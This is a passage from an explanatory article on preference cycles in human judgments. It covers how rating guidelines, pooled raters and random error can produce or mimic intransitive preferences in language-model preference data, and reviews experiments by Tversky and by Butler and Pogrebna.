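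When Kivetz and Simonson asked other participants to explain their choices, people cited an attribute as a reason 59% of the time if both options had a value for it, and 40% of the time if only one did. People also treated missing values in ways that suited their choice. They were twice as likely to hold a missing value against an option that was worse on the shared attribute as against one that was better.

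Supplying the missing information may not remove the cycle. When Kivetz and Simonson replaced each missing value in the computer problem with an average one, the majorities reversed: 64% chose B over A, 70% chose C over B, and 62% chose A over C. With the values filled in, each of these winners is better on two of the three attributes, so choosing the option that is better on more attributes would produce this cycle. But the percentages describe groups, which may combine people with different tastes.

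Asking participants to rate the importance of each attribute before choosing was more effective. The share who chose computer B over C fell from 64% to 43%, and the share who chose yogurt C over A fell from 70% to 50%. With these ratings, the majority choices did not form a cycle for either computers or yogurts.

Raters of language model responses face a similar problem when only some responses contain code or cite sources, because they can compare two responses on either attribute only if both have it. The parallel is imperfect because the customer doesn't know Club A's driving time, whereas a rater can see that a response has no sources and can mark it down for that.

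### Priority clauses in published guidelines

Developers have long known that trade-offs make labelling inconsistent. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers had to choose the best of four summaries that might each have different flaws, and the researchers found it hard to be consistent even when they did the labelling themselves. Labelling guidelines often deal with this inconsistency by ranking the attributes and adding a rule for close cases.

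In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) told raters to prioritise instruction following, correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order, and to favour the higher priority when two conflicted. Raters could not record a tie, so if two responses were "tied in all other aspects", they were to prefer the shorter one.

Taken literally, an instruction to compare accuracy first and use length only to break exact ties is the strict lexicographic rule, which cannot produce a cycle. But raters can only report ties as they perceive them. If a rater can't tell an accuracy of 7 from a 6, or a 6 from a 5, but can tell a 7 from a 5, they end up applying the threshold rule, which produces the cycle at the start of this section. Forbidding ties makes this more likely, because raters then decide every close comparison by length.

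The successor guideline, in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), is less prone to cycles because raters score each response from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness and keep their preferences consistent with those scores. A cycle therefore cannot include responses with different overall scores. When the overall scores are equal, raters consider correctness, coherence and finally length. Three responses that all score 4 can still form a cycle if the rater compares them side by side and ignores differences below an unstated threshold.

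Under that guideline, raters should also judge mistakes by their overall impact "rather than how many there are". An answer that names the right winner of a football tournament but gets the date and city wrong should rank above one whose only mistake is the winner.

In OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluations of InstructGPT, printed in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the attribute that takes priority depends on the two outputs being compared. For most tasks, labelers were to favour the more truthful and harmless output. But they were to favour the more helpful output if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not high-stakes.

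This exception has two thresholds, and either can produce a cycle. Suppose "slightly less truthful" means at most one point and "much more helpful" means at least three. Three responses score 7, 6 and 5 for truthfulness and 1, 4 and 7 for helpfulness. Under the exception, the second response beats the first and the third beats the second. But the first beats the third, because a two-point gap in truthfulness is too large for the exception.

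The other threshold produces the opposite cycle. Suppose "slightly" covers gaps of up to two points, and the helpfulness scores are 2, 4 and 6. The exception then applies only between the first and third responses. The first beats the second and the second beats the third on truthfulness, but the third beats the first on helpfulness.

The high-stakes condition does not cause cycles, because it depends on the task and so is the same for every response to a prompt. OpenAI also told labelers to use their best judgment, so the labelers may not have applied the clause this mechanically.

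None of these examples shows that raters' preferences formed cycles. The two HelpSteer datasets could not show any, because they contain only two responses per prompt.

### Rewording the instruction

A guideline avoids cycles if it makes raters judge each response against a fixed standard before comparing it with another. The table shows how five rewordings would treat the three responses from the start of this section.

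| Instruction | Result for responses 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| Choose the more accurate; use length only after an exact tie | 1, then 2, then 3 |
| Treat one point of accuracy as worth 100 words | 3, then 2, then 1 |
| Count 6 or above as accurate; within each group, choose the shorter | 2, then 1, then 3 |
| Record a tie if accuracy is about the same | 1 beats 3; the other pairs tie |
| Rank all three together | Any order the rater settles on |

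Under the first instruction, a slightly more accurate response wins however long it is, which is the problem the threshold was meant to solve.

The second sets a fixed exchange rate between attributes, which turns the comparison into a weighted sum. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a system for grading research reports written by AI, has a language model choose weights that sum to 1 based on the task description. The weights can differ between tasks but are the same for every response to a given task. Developers who converted the UltraFeedback dataset's scores into preferences used a simpler rate, weighting four attributes equally by averaging their scores.

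Someone has to choose the rate, and that choice may determine which response comes first. Response 3 comes first at 100 words per point, but response 1 does at 200. Raters may also disagree about what rate is suitable. In one comparison from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), four labelers preferred a summary with broader coverage but an inaccurate claim, and three preferred an accurate one that missed the general point.

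A fixed rate also lets brevity make up for any error, if the response is short enough. *Ratings and rankings* (2011), a study of composite indices, criticises weighted sums for allowing this kind of full compensation. It warns too that an attribute's stated weight may not match its real influence. If nearly every response gets the same score for coherence, even a large weight on coherence will decide few comparisons. One remedy the study suggests, a method similar to Condorcet's majority comparisons, would make cycles possible again.

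Fixed groups, as in the third instruction, also ignore small differences, but the cut-off between groups is arbitrary. With a cut-off of 6, the difference between 7 and 6 doesn't count, but the equal difference between 6 and 5 decides the comparison. Raising the cut-off to 7 changes the order to 1, 3, 2. Broad groups also discard information. In the HelpSteer2 data, Wang and colleagues found that raters had a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

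Recording ties avoids a cycle by leaving close comparisons undecided. *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual language model, instructed raters to mark "Both good" when two responses followed the guidelines to a similar degree. But a tie gives developers no preference between close responses, which are often the ones they most need help separating. Raters were therefore also told to use ties sparingly.

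A single ranking of all the responses cannot contain a cycle, but the rater's pairwise judgments may still conflict. For *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, annotators scored each response, compared those with identical scores in pairs, and then combined the results into one complete ranking. An annotator whose pairwise judgments formed a cycle would have had to overrule at least one of them, and the final ranking would not show which.

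## Pooling raters who weigh attributes differently

Pooling the preferences of raters who judge by different attributes can produce a Condorcet cycle, even when no single rater's preferences contain one. Suppose three people judge the responses scored in the first section, where A is the most accurate, B the shortest and C the most complete. The first person judges by accuracy alone and ranks them A, B, C. The second wants a short answer and ranks them B, C, A. The third judges by completeness and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

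A single rater using the majority-of-attributes rule would count the same votes, with each vote coming from an attribute instead of a person. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles in voting in 1785, and *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) calls them "the primary source of paradoxes in voting". The earlier probabilities also apply to pooled raters, so three raters with independent random rankings of three responses produce a cycle 5.6% of the time, and a very large group does so 8.8% of the time.

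Majority voting, like counting attributes, ignores how much better one response is than another. If each rater gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third, all three responses tie with 3 points. But a pairwise label doesn't record the size of a preference, and one rater's point may not be worth the same as another's.

Real raters also don't always make the same choice when shown the same pair again. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give each annotator a separate Bradley–Terry model and average the choice probabilities. The averages can form a cycle even though no annotator's own preferences do. If the three raters above each give their first, second and third choices scores of 2, 1 and 0, the average preference probability is 53% at each step of the cycle. Tripling the scores makes the raters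 more decisive and raises the average to 64%, but no multiple of these scores raises it above 67%. Researchers would need well over a thousand judgments of each pair to distinguish 53% from an even split.

### What pooled labels can show

The usual training methods treat annotators as interchangeable, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Most of these methods use only the share of people who prefer one response to another. A share of 67% on each step of a loop could come from equal numbers of the three types of single-minded rater, or from raters who all use the majority-of-attributes rule but pick the wrong response one time in three. If each rater judges only one pair, no number of labels can distinguish these two groups.

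Having each rater judge all three pairs makes the difference easy to see. No rater in the first group gives a circular triad. In the second group, 8/27 of the raters give the majority cycle and 1/27 give its opposite, so a third give a circular triad.

Raters who judge only two pairs each cannot complete a circular triad, but their answers still provide indirect evidence of how common these triads are. For any two steps of the loop, such as A over B and B over C, raters in the first group agree with exactly one of the two 67% of the time, and raters in the second group do so 44% of the time. Averaged over the three possible choices of two steps, this rate is always two thirds of the share of raters who have no circular triad. Developers could estimate that share if they assigned pairs at random and recorded which rater judged which pairs.

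Pooled percentages can show that individual raters hold cyclic preferences only when the cycle is very strong. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps, so the three percentages for a group of consistent raters add up to at most 200%. Random mistakes can't raise the total above that limit. If 70% of a large group agreed with each step, the total would be 210%, and some raters would have to hold cyclic preferences. The same limit applies to a single LLM judge that switches between consistent rankings from run to run.

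Few datasets allow the more direct test. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026), for example, studies a setting in which people compare AI models on a given prompt and each person sees only a few of the models. The remedy depends on whether a cycle comes from pooling raters or from the individual raters themselves. Developers could train a separate reward model for each of the three single-minded raters, and all three models would fit, but splitting the data by rater does not help if each rater has a cycle.

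### Two attributes and the median rater

Raters can also form a group cycle without ignoring any attribute, even when they all use weighted sums and differ only in the weights. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that when people value responses this way, alignment is an instance of linear social choice. Whether majority preferences can cycle then depends on the number of attributes.

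With two attributes, an odd number of raters and no ties, it cannot. Let w be a rater's weight on accuracy and 1 − w the weight on completeness. The rater prefers A to B when

w × (A's lead in accuracy) + (1 − w) × (A's lead in completeness) > 0.

The left side is linear in w, so it changes sign at most once as w goes from 0 to 1. If we order the raters by w, those who prefer A to B are therefore all at one end. If the median rater prefers A to B, so does everyone on at least one side of the median, and together they form a majority. The majority therefore agrees with the median rater on every pair. That rater's preferences contain no cycle because they come from a weighted sum.

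Elkind and colleagues call preferences of this kind single-crossing, meaning that the voters form a one-dimensional spectrum. The responses from the first section give an example. A scored 4 for accuracy and 3 for completeness, B scored 3 and 2, and C scored 2 and 4.

| Weight on accuracy | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Above 2/3 | A, B, C |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | A, C, B |
| Below 1/3 | C, A, B |

If five raters have accuracy weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the median rater ranks the responses A, C, B. All five prefer A to B, three prefer A to C, and three prefer C to B, so the majority preferences match the median rater's ranking.

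The proof also works when some raters like long answers and others dislike them, as long as everyone values accuracy. We can then describe each rater by one number, the value of extra length relative to a point of accuracy. This number is negative for raters who dislike length, but the difference in value between two responses is still a linear function of it.

Raters may even have different ideal lengths. Suppose each rater subtracts k(length − p)² from the accuracy score, where p is that rater's ideal length and k is the same for everyone. When a rater compares two responses, the p² terms cancel, so the difference between the scores is again linear, this time in p. A cycle with two attributes becomes possible if raters disagree about which direction is better on both, for instance if they disagree about whether answers should be long or short and whether they should be formal or casual.

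With three attributes, raters no longer have to fall along a line. The table below adds the concision scores from the first section (2 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C). Each rater gives one attribute a weight of 0.6 and the other two a weight of 0.2 each.

| Rater's main attribute | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Completeness | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
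| Concision | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 produce the same rankings, with totals of 3.1, 3.0 and 2.9, so the majority preferences can form a cycle even when raters nearly agree on the weights.

### Agreement that prevents cycles

A cycle among raters with similar weights is easy to break, because it occurs only when the responses are nearly equal in overall quality. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, raising A's score by just over 0.1 on every attribute makes a majority prefer A to C, and the cycle disappears. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the increase has to exceed 0.4.

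As with attributes, if everyone agrees that A is better than C, no third response B can form a cycle with them. A cycle would require one majority to prefer C to B and another to prefer B to A. These majorities would share at least one member, who would have to prefer C to A. Such agreement may help explain why, as Halpern and colleagues note, the standard methods have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

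Raters can also disagree without producing a cycle. For A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, the group must include people with each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and these people must together make up more than half the group. When Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings at random, about 6% of the draws gave a cycle.

Single-peaked preferences, described earlier for benchmark metrics, exclude one of those rankings. If each rater has an ideal length and prefers whichever response is closer to it, nobody ranks the response of middle length last. Cycles can still occur when raters' ideal points have two or more dimensions, such as length and formality. Elkind and colleagues also cite several studies suggesting that Condorcet cycles are rare in real elections.

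### Cycles among many responses

Elections usually have few candidates, but a language model can write any number of responses to a prompt. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, at least one preference cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

They assume that each labeler has a complete, strict ranking of all n responses and draws it independently from a Luce model. In this model every response has a positive weight. The labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, picks a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and continues down the list. All the weights lie between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum. With at least three labelers and at least three responses,

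P(at least one majority cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on n. The probability grows with the number of responses. Dong and colleagues describe it as growing with the number of annotators, which is a different claim and, as shown below, generally false in this model.

The proof divides the responses into separate groups of three. Rankings within one group are independent of rankings within another, and each group has some minimum chance of containing a cycle. With three labelers and equal weights, that chance is 1/18, the 5.6% from before. For n responses, where n is a multiple of three, the chance that no group contains a cycle is therefore (17/18)^(n/3). The probability of a cycle is thus at least 44% with 30 responses and 85% with 100. InstructGPT's labelers ranked at most nine responses, for which the bound is only 16%.

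With unequal weights, the guarantee is much weaker. If q is the smallest weight divided by the largest, the proof gives each group of three a chance of at least (q²/6)^m, where m is the number of labelers. For three labelers and a largest weight twice the smallest, this is 1 in 13,824, and the bound reaches 50% only at about 29,000 responses. For five labelers, it takes about 17 million. The true probabilities are higher, but the proof does not show by how much.

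### One cycle and the share of cycles

The theorem concerns the existence of at least one cycle, which can be nearly certain even when cycles are very rare. For three labelers, we can calculate the chance that a particular triple cycles. Each labeler must hold a different one of the three rankings that the cycle needs, so for responses with weights a, b and c,

P(cycle) = 12(abc)² / [(a + b + c)³(a + b)(b + c)(c + a)].

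The chance falls quickly when labelers can tell which responses are better. In the table, the best response is as far ahead of the middle one as the middle one is ahead of the worst.

| Chance that a labeler prefers each response to the next best | Chance that the triple cycles |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5.6% |
| 67% | 2.5% |
| 75% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.01% |

Thirty responses contain 4,060 triples. If all the responses have equal weight, we expect about 226 of these triples to form cycles. If each response has twice the weight of the next, so that labelers prefer it to the next two times in three, we expect only one or two. With 300 responses weighted this way, the chance of at least one cycle is above 90%, but fewer than one in 200,000 triples forms a cycle. A developer who compares a few responses of clearly different quality will therefore rarely see a cycle of this kind.

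A cycle can also leave out the best response. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle while a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. The fourth is a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. Whether one exists matters for Nash learning from human feedback, covered later. According to *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022), if three voters each pick a ranking of n options uniformly at random, the chance of a Condorcet winner is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of options about halves it. Liu and colleagues extend this rate, up to logarithmic factors, to Luce models with bounded weights.

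That extension requires the weights to be bounded. If each response has twice the weight of the next, the top response beats its closest rival 74% of the time with three labelers, and beats the others even more often. The chance of a Condorcet winner then doesn't fall to zero, however many responses there are. Bounded weights are more plausible when all the responses come from one model and are similar in quality.

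### Small panels and large populations

The theorem is weaker evidence against scalar reward models than it appears. In the Luce model, a labeler prefers one response to another with probability equal to the first response's weight divided by the sum of both responses' weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the logarithm of the weight as the score, so a scalar reward model could match the population's preference probabilities exactly. The cycles arise because Liu and colleagues keep the number of labelers fixed, and a small panel's majority sometimes differs from the population's.

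Adding labelers removes these cycles when the weights differ. If labelers prefer A to B and B to C two times in three, a panel of three produces a cycle 2.5% of the time, and a panel of 101 does so less than one time in a million. Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, proves a general version for a fixed set of options. The chance of a cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows, unless some mixture of the voters' possible preference distributions already has a cycle or would have one if its ties were broken in some way. Equal weights fall under this exception because every pair is tied, so the chance of a cycle among three responses stays near 8.8% even in a huge group.

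Liu and colleagues' result still matters to a developer who wants to follow the majority of a particular small panel. But most developers presumably want to learn what a wider population prefers, and for them these cycles are sampling error that a reward model should smooth out.

If lasting differences in taste divide the population into three equal groups, one judging by accuracy, one by completeness and one by concision, adding raters makes the cycle among A, B and C more certain. If raters differ only in how they weigh two attributes that they all value, the majority's preferences contain no cycle, however many responses they compare. The Luce model describes neither population, because it makes every ranking possible and has no groups with different tastes.

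## Telling real cycles from random error in people's choices

Even a rater with a consistent ranking will sometimes produce a cycle by mistake, so a cycle in one person's choices is weak evidence of a cyclic preference until we know how many cycles that person's mistakes alone would produce. To find out, we need a way to count cycles and an estimate of how often the rater makes mistakes.

### Counting circular triads

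Suppose a rater compares every pair among five responses and picks a winner each time. Five responses form ten groups of three, but we don't have to check each group, because the number of wins per response is enough. In a consistent group of three, one response beats the other two. In a circular triad each response wins once, so none of them does. A response with s wins beats both members of s(s − 1)/2 pairs, and adding these numbers up counts the consistent groups. With n responses, the number of circular triads is therefore

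T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2.

Suppose five responses are compared in pairs and win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. If w is the number of wins for a response, adding up w(w − 1)/2 for all five gives the number of groups of three that are not circular. Here the sum is 6 + 1 + 1 = 8, so two of the ten groups are circular. With wins of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the sum is 10 and no group is circular.

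The statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith turned this count, T, into a coefficient of consistency, ζ = 1 − T/T_max. The largest possible count for n responses, T_max, is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. For five responses, T_max is 5, so the rater with two circular triads scores 0.6.

A rater who flips a coin for every pair produces a circular triad in 25% of groups of three responses, because two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs are cycles. This rater's coefficient averages 0.5 with five responses, 0.25 with ten and 0.03 with a hundred. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) shows that it drops because the largest possible share of circular triads falls towards 25% as the number of responses grows. The share of circular triads is therefore easier to compare across studies. The paper also shows that when some pairs are missing,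 the share among groups with all three comparisons is an unbiased estimate if chance alone decides which pairs the rater sees.

A rater with few circular triads isn't necessarily reliable. As Pokharel and colleagues point out, someone who makes up a new random ranking on every pass has none. A rater who firmly holds a cyclic preference produces the same circular triads every time, so only repeated judgments of the same pairs can distinguish a firm cycle from one caused by carelessness.

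### Measuring the strength of a cycle

With enough repetitions, we can estimate a preference probability for each pair and ask how far the three probabilities are from fitting a single set of scores. The usual measure is the sum of the log-odds around the loop,

log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) + log-odds(C over A).

The sum is zero when Bradley–Terry scores fit exactly. If the rater judges each pair once, e raised to the power of the sum is the probability of the loop divided by the probability of its reverse. The sum is also the loop's curl in HodgeRank, a method that splits pairwise data into a part that scores can explain and parts that they can't.

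Curl is not the same as a cycle, as these examples show.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Log-odds sum | Strictest condition that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 0 | Bradley–Terry |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.41 | Strong stochastic transitivity |
| 70% | 60% | 55% | 1.05 | Weak stochastic transitivity |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | 2.08 | None: there is a cycle |

In the third row, the rater picks A over C less often than A over B, which violates strong stochastic transitivity. There is still no cycle, because A beats both B and C, and B beats C. A violation of strong transitivity therefore shows that Bradley–Terry doesn't fit, but it doesn't necessarily mean there is a cycle. Unless there are ties, a violation of weak stochastic transitivity is always a cycle in the preference probabilities.

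Pokharel and colleagues describe the coefficient of consistency as a summary of the curl's size. That description needs care when the rater judges each pair only once. If we record each win as +1 and each loss as −1, the sum around a circular triad is 3 or −3, but the sum around a consistent group of three is 1 or −1, so even a perfect ranking has some curl in every group.

### How many cycles error produces

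Suppose a rater ranks A above B and B above C, and makes a mistake on each comparison independently with probability e. To choose A over B, B over C and C over A, the rater must slip on the last pair only, which has probability e(1 − e)². The opposite cycle takes two slips and has probability e²(1 − e). Adding the two gives

P(cycle) = e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

If a rater judges the same pair twice, the judgments disagree when exactly one is a mistake, which has probability 2e(1 − e). Error alone therefore produces cycles half as often as repeated judgments disagree. This rule also holds on average for a group of raters who differ in how careful they are, because it holds for each rater.

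The usual way to check annotators' consistency is to give them some items again later. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes counting consistent groups of three instead, which avoids a second session. It corrects for chance with a kappa coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect consistency. If annotators guess and can't record ties, 75% of groups of three are consistent and 50% of repeated choices match. Under the error model above, the kappas for both checks equal 1 − 4e(1 − e), so either check is enough if error is the only problem. If the kappa for groups of three is clearly lower than the kappa for repeats, equal random errors can't be the whole explanation.

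*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how often people repeat their choices between real assistant responses. Its participants compared two answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 (68%). The 32% reversal rate implies an error rate of 20% per judgment, at which about 16% of groups of three responses would contain a cycle from error alone.

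Participants repeated 74% of the choices they had first marked "much better" but only 59% of those marked "slightly better". The baseline cycle rates expected from random error are 13% and 21% respectively, compared with 25% for coin-flipping. Error therefore produces the most cycles in close comparisons, which are also the most likely to involve a real trade-off.

These baselines are rough. With 75 comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, which puts the overall baseline between about 11% and 21%. Participants could also answer "about the same", and a repeat with that answer counted as a failure to agree. If half of the 24 failures were ties and we exclude them, 12 of the remaining 63 choices reversed and the baseline falls below 10%. Some participants may also have changed their minds over the three days. We can't tell from this study how many cycles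 occurred, because each query had only two responses.

### When errors are unequal

The baseline assumes that the rater is equally likely to make an error on every pair. The next table shows what happens when the error rate differs between pairs. "A–C" is the comparison between the rater's first and third choices, and the repeat rate is an average over the three pairs.

| Error on A–B and B–C | Error on A–C | Repeats that disagree | Predicted cycles | Actual cycles |
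|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 32% | 16% | 16% |
| 25% | 5% | 28% | 14% | 9% |
| 5% | 25% | 19% | 9% | 23% |

When the widest gap in the ranking is the easiest to judge, as in the second row, the baseline is too high and a researcher who uses it will tend to undercount real cycles. The problem is more serious in the last row, which is based on an example from *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023), because a rater with a single fixed ranking produces more than twice the predicted number of cycles, nearly all in the same direction.

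That can happen when responses trade one attribute against another. The rater's first choice may be far more accurate than the third but also far longer, while neighbouring responses differ only a little on both. The rater may find the large trade-off harder to weigh than the two small ones, even though the choice matters more.

Estimating the error rate from repeated choices also assumes that raters judge each repeat afresh and that their preferences stay the same between sessions. Raters who remember their earlier choice may repeat it, mistakes included, so disagreements between repeats understate the error rate. If raters' preferences change between sessions, disagreements overstate it. These raters contradict their earlier choices, but they produce no cycles within a session if they follow one ranking throughout it.

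### Tversky's gambles and applicants

A more direct approach is to test a rater many times on the same pairs, as Tversky did in 1969 to look for cycles from the threshold rule. He built five gambles. The first offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less but raised the chance of winning by 1/24, so the last offered an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Cards showed the prizes as numbers but the chances only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability easy to ignore. Tversky expected some people to choose the higher prize when two gambles were neighbours and the better chance when they were far apart.

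Tversky first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates for this pattern, and eight showed it. Over five weekly sessions, those eight judged every pair 20 times. He mixed in unrelated gambles so that they would not remember their earlier answers. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, all in the predicted direction. One chose the higher prize 75%, 85%, 80% and 85% of the time in the four pairs of neighbouring gambles, but chose the last gamble over the first 85% of the time. Tversky's test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of the eight.

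The students were unaware of this. One said he chose the option with the larger prize when the chances of winning were close, and the option with the better chance when they were far apart. When asked whether this could make his choices inconsistent, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

Tversky's second experiment is closer to judging responses. He asked 36 undergraduates to choose between hypothetical college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Applicants with more ability always had lower scores on the other two. Fifteen students passed a screening session, which required them to favour the applicant with more ability when the difference in ability was clear, and the other applicant when it was small. Tversky used their answers to estimate how large a difference in ability each student ignored, and designed new applicants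 around that threshold. About two weeks later, the students judged each pair of these applicants three times. Cycles appeared in 30.7% of the groups of three applicants, compared with 19.9% expected under the best-fitting transitive preferences and 25% under guessing.

Tversky tested the selected students on new choices, so the screening doesn't invalidate these results. But because the students were selected, the results don't show how common cycles are. The number of students who showed the screening pattern also depended on the gambles. When 36 other students saw three versions of the gambles, 13 showed the pattern with the original set, six with larger steps in probability, and eight with smaller steps in prize money.

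### Changing preferences without a cycle

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that Tversky's data were consistent with preferences that change but never cycle. They describe a professor who lets a student propose two of three meeting places and always picks the nearer one. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking of the places changes with the day. Over many weeks, she picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. As in a Condorcet cycle, with days in place of voters, her combined choices violate weak stochastic transitivity even though she has a consistent ranking every day.

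Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested the 200% limit on the sum of the three percentages around a loop, which holds for one person with changing rankings as well as for a group. Five gambles give 20 such limits, which they tested together. They also corrected Tversky's statistical test, which relied on a distribution that doesn't apply to hypotheses of this kind. Six of Tversky's eight students exceeded at least one limit, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount.

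They then ran the gambles again with 18 unscreened students. Each student judged every pair 20 times in three sets: an updated version of Tversky's gambles, gambles with equal average payoffs, and gambles for goods such as coffee or films. Of the 54 tests, 23 showed no violation and only two showed a significant one, about what chance would produce. But both came from the same student, with p-values below 0.01, so that student may well have had a real cycle.

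The replication also shows that a raw count of circular triads can't tell us much. Regenwetter and colleagues took each student's 20 passes through the pairs separately and counted cycles in up to 200 groups of three. The student with significant violations had 29 and 46 circular triads in the two sets, while other students had as many as 55 without a significant violation.

These results show that cycles strong enough to break the 200% limit are rare, but not that people have no cycles. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) gives an example. Suppose someone has a cyclic preference a third of the time, the opposite cycle another third, and a consistent ranking the rest of the time. The opposite cycles cancel in the totals, so the percentages fit a ranking perfectly even though the person's preferences are cyclic two thirds of the time.

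A person with no cycles can also exceed the 200% limit if their error rate differs between pairs. Suppose someone ranks A above B and B above C, and chooses wrongly in 10% of comparisons between neighbours in the ranking and 30% of comparisons between A and C. They choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and C over A 30% of the time, which adds up to 210%. If the error rate is the same for every pair, mistakes can't push the total above 200%. Unequal error rates can also push the total for pooled raters above 200%.

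### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

Percentages for separate pairs discard the information about which choices a person made together. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, kept that information by having 100 students at the University of Warwick judge the same pairs twice, with other tasks in between. The students chose between lotteries in 11 groups of three, and each was paid according to one randomly drawn question. In one group, the options were:

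- a likely £15, with two chances in three of £15 and one of £3
- a sure £10
- a long shot, with one chance in three of £27 and two of £5.

Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will form a cycle here. The likely £15 pays more than the sure £10 two times in three, the sure £10 pays more than the long shot two times in three, and the long shot pays more than the likely £15 five times in nine. The students' cycles mostly ran in the opposite direction. On average, 71.5% chose the sure £10 over the likely £15, 64.5% chose the long shot over the sure £10, and 73% chose the likely £15 over the long shot.

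Across the ten groups of lotteries that Butler and Pogrebna designed to produce cycles, 26.5% of the students' sets of three choices were cyclic. In the eleventh group, a control with more conventional lotteries, 6% were. Students repeated their choices 68.1% of the time, almost exactly the rate in the study of assistant responses, so the baseline from equal errors is again 16%.

The repeated cycles are harder to explain by error. The 100 students each judged ten groups twice, and they repeated the same cycle in 117 of those 1,000 cases. A 20% error rate on every pair would produce about 17 repeats, and no equal error rate would produce more than about 31. Unequal error rates could produce 117, but only if students were nearly guessing between their first and third choices, with an error rate of about 45% on that pair and 13% on the other two. If those rates applied throughout, they would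 also produce cycles 35% of the time, well above the observed 26.5%.

In the group with the likely £15, 59% of students had a cycle the first time and 60% the second. For people with fixed rankings who are right at least half the time on every pair, independent errors can't produce cycles more than 50% of the time, however unequal the errors are. Butler and Pogrebna also found that the 51 students who changed the fewest choices between rounds averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, compared with 4.6 for the rest. If careless choices caused most of the cycles, these more consistent students should have had fewer.

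When the students chose from all three lotteries at once, 48.5% picked the sure £10, but only 35.5% picked it when the long shot was the only alternative. No mixture of fixed rankings allows this, because anyone who ranks the sure £10 first also ranks it above the long shot. But this result doesn't prove that the pairwise preferences were cyclic, since seeing a third option may have changed how students compared the other two.

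### Estimating error separately for each pair

Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, accounted for unequal errors with a model that gives each pair of options its own error rate. Each person has one of the eight possible patterns of true preference among three options, and two of those patterns are cycles. The model assumes that true preferences stay fixed during a short session, so if a person judges the same pair twice in that session and the answers differ, one of them must be an error. If 18% of the repeats on one pair disagree, for example, each judgment of that pair has a 10% chance of error.

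Judging each of three pairs twice gives 64 possible sets of answers. The model predicts how often each set occurs from the three error rates and the shares of the eight patterns. The test for cycles checks whether the fit gets significantly worse when the shares of both cyclic patterns are set to zero.

Applied to Butler and Pogrebna's data, the model estimated that about 11% of the true patterns were cycles in the direction that favours the likelier winner, and about 18% were cycles in the other direction. The evidence for cycles was statistically significant in four of the 11 groups of lotteries. Birnbaum and Butler agree that the cycles were not all errors. Birnbaum describes the evidence as modest, while Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, takes the reanalysis as general support for the original finding.

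A group result can't show whether a few people have cycles all the time or many people have them occasionally. For the 2021 study, Birnbaum had 24 students judge four of the same groups of lotteries twice in each of 30 short sessions, and left out two who seemed to answer at random. Seven of the remaining 22 showed significant evidence of a cyclic preference at least part of the time. One held the same cycle in an estimated 95% of cases. Another started with mostly consistent rankings, but in the last eight sessions gave the same cycle in every group of lotteries without error. This student's overall percentages stayed within the 200% limit for every group, so a test of those totals would have missed the cycle.

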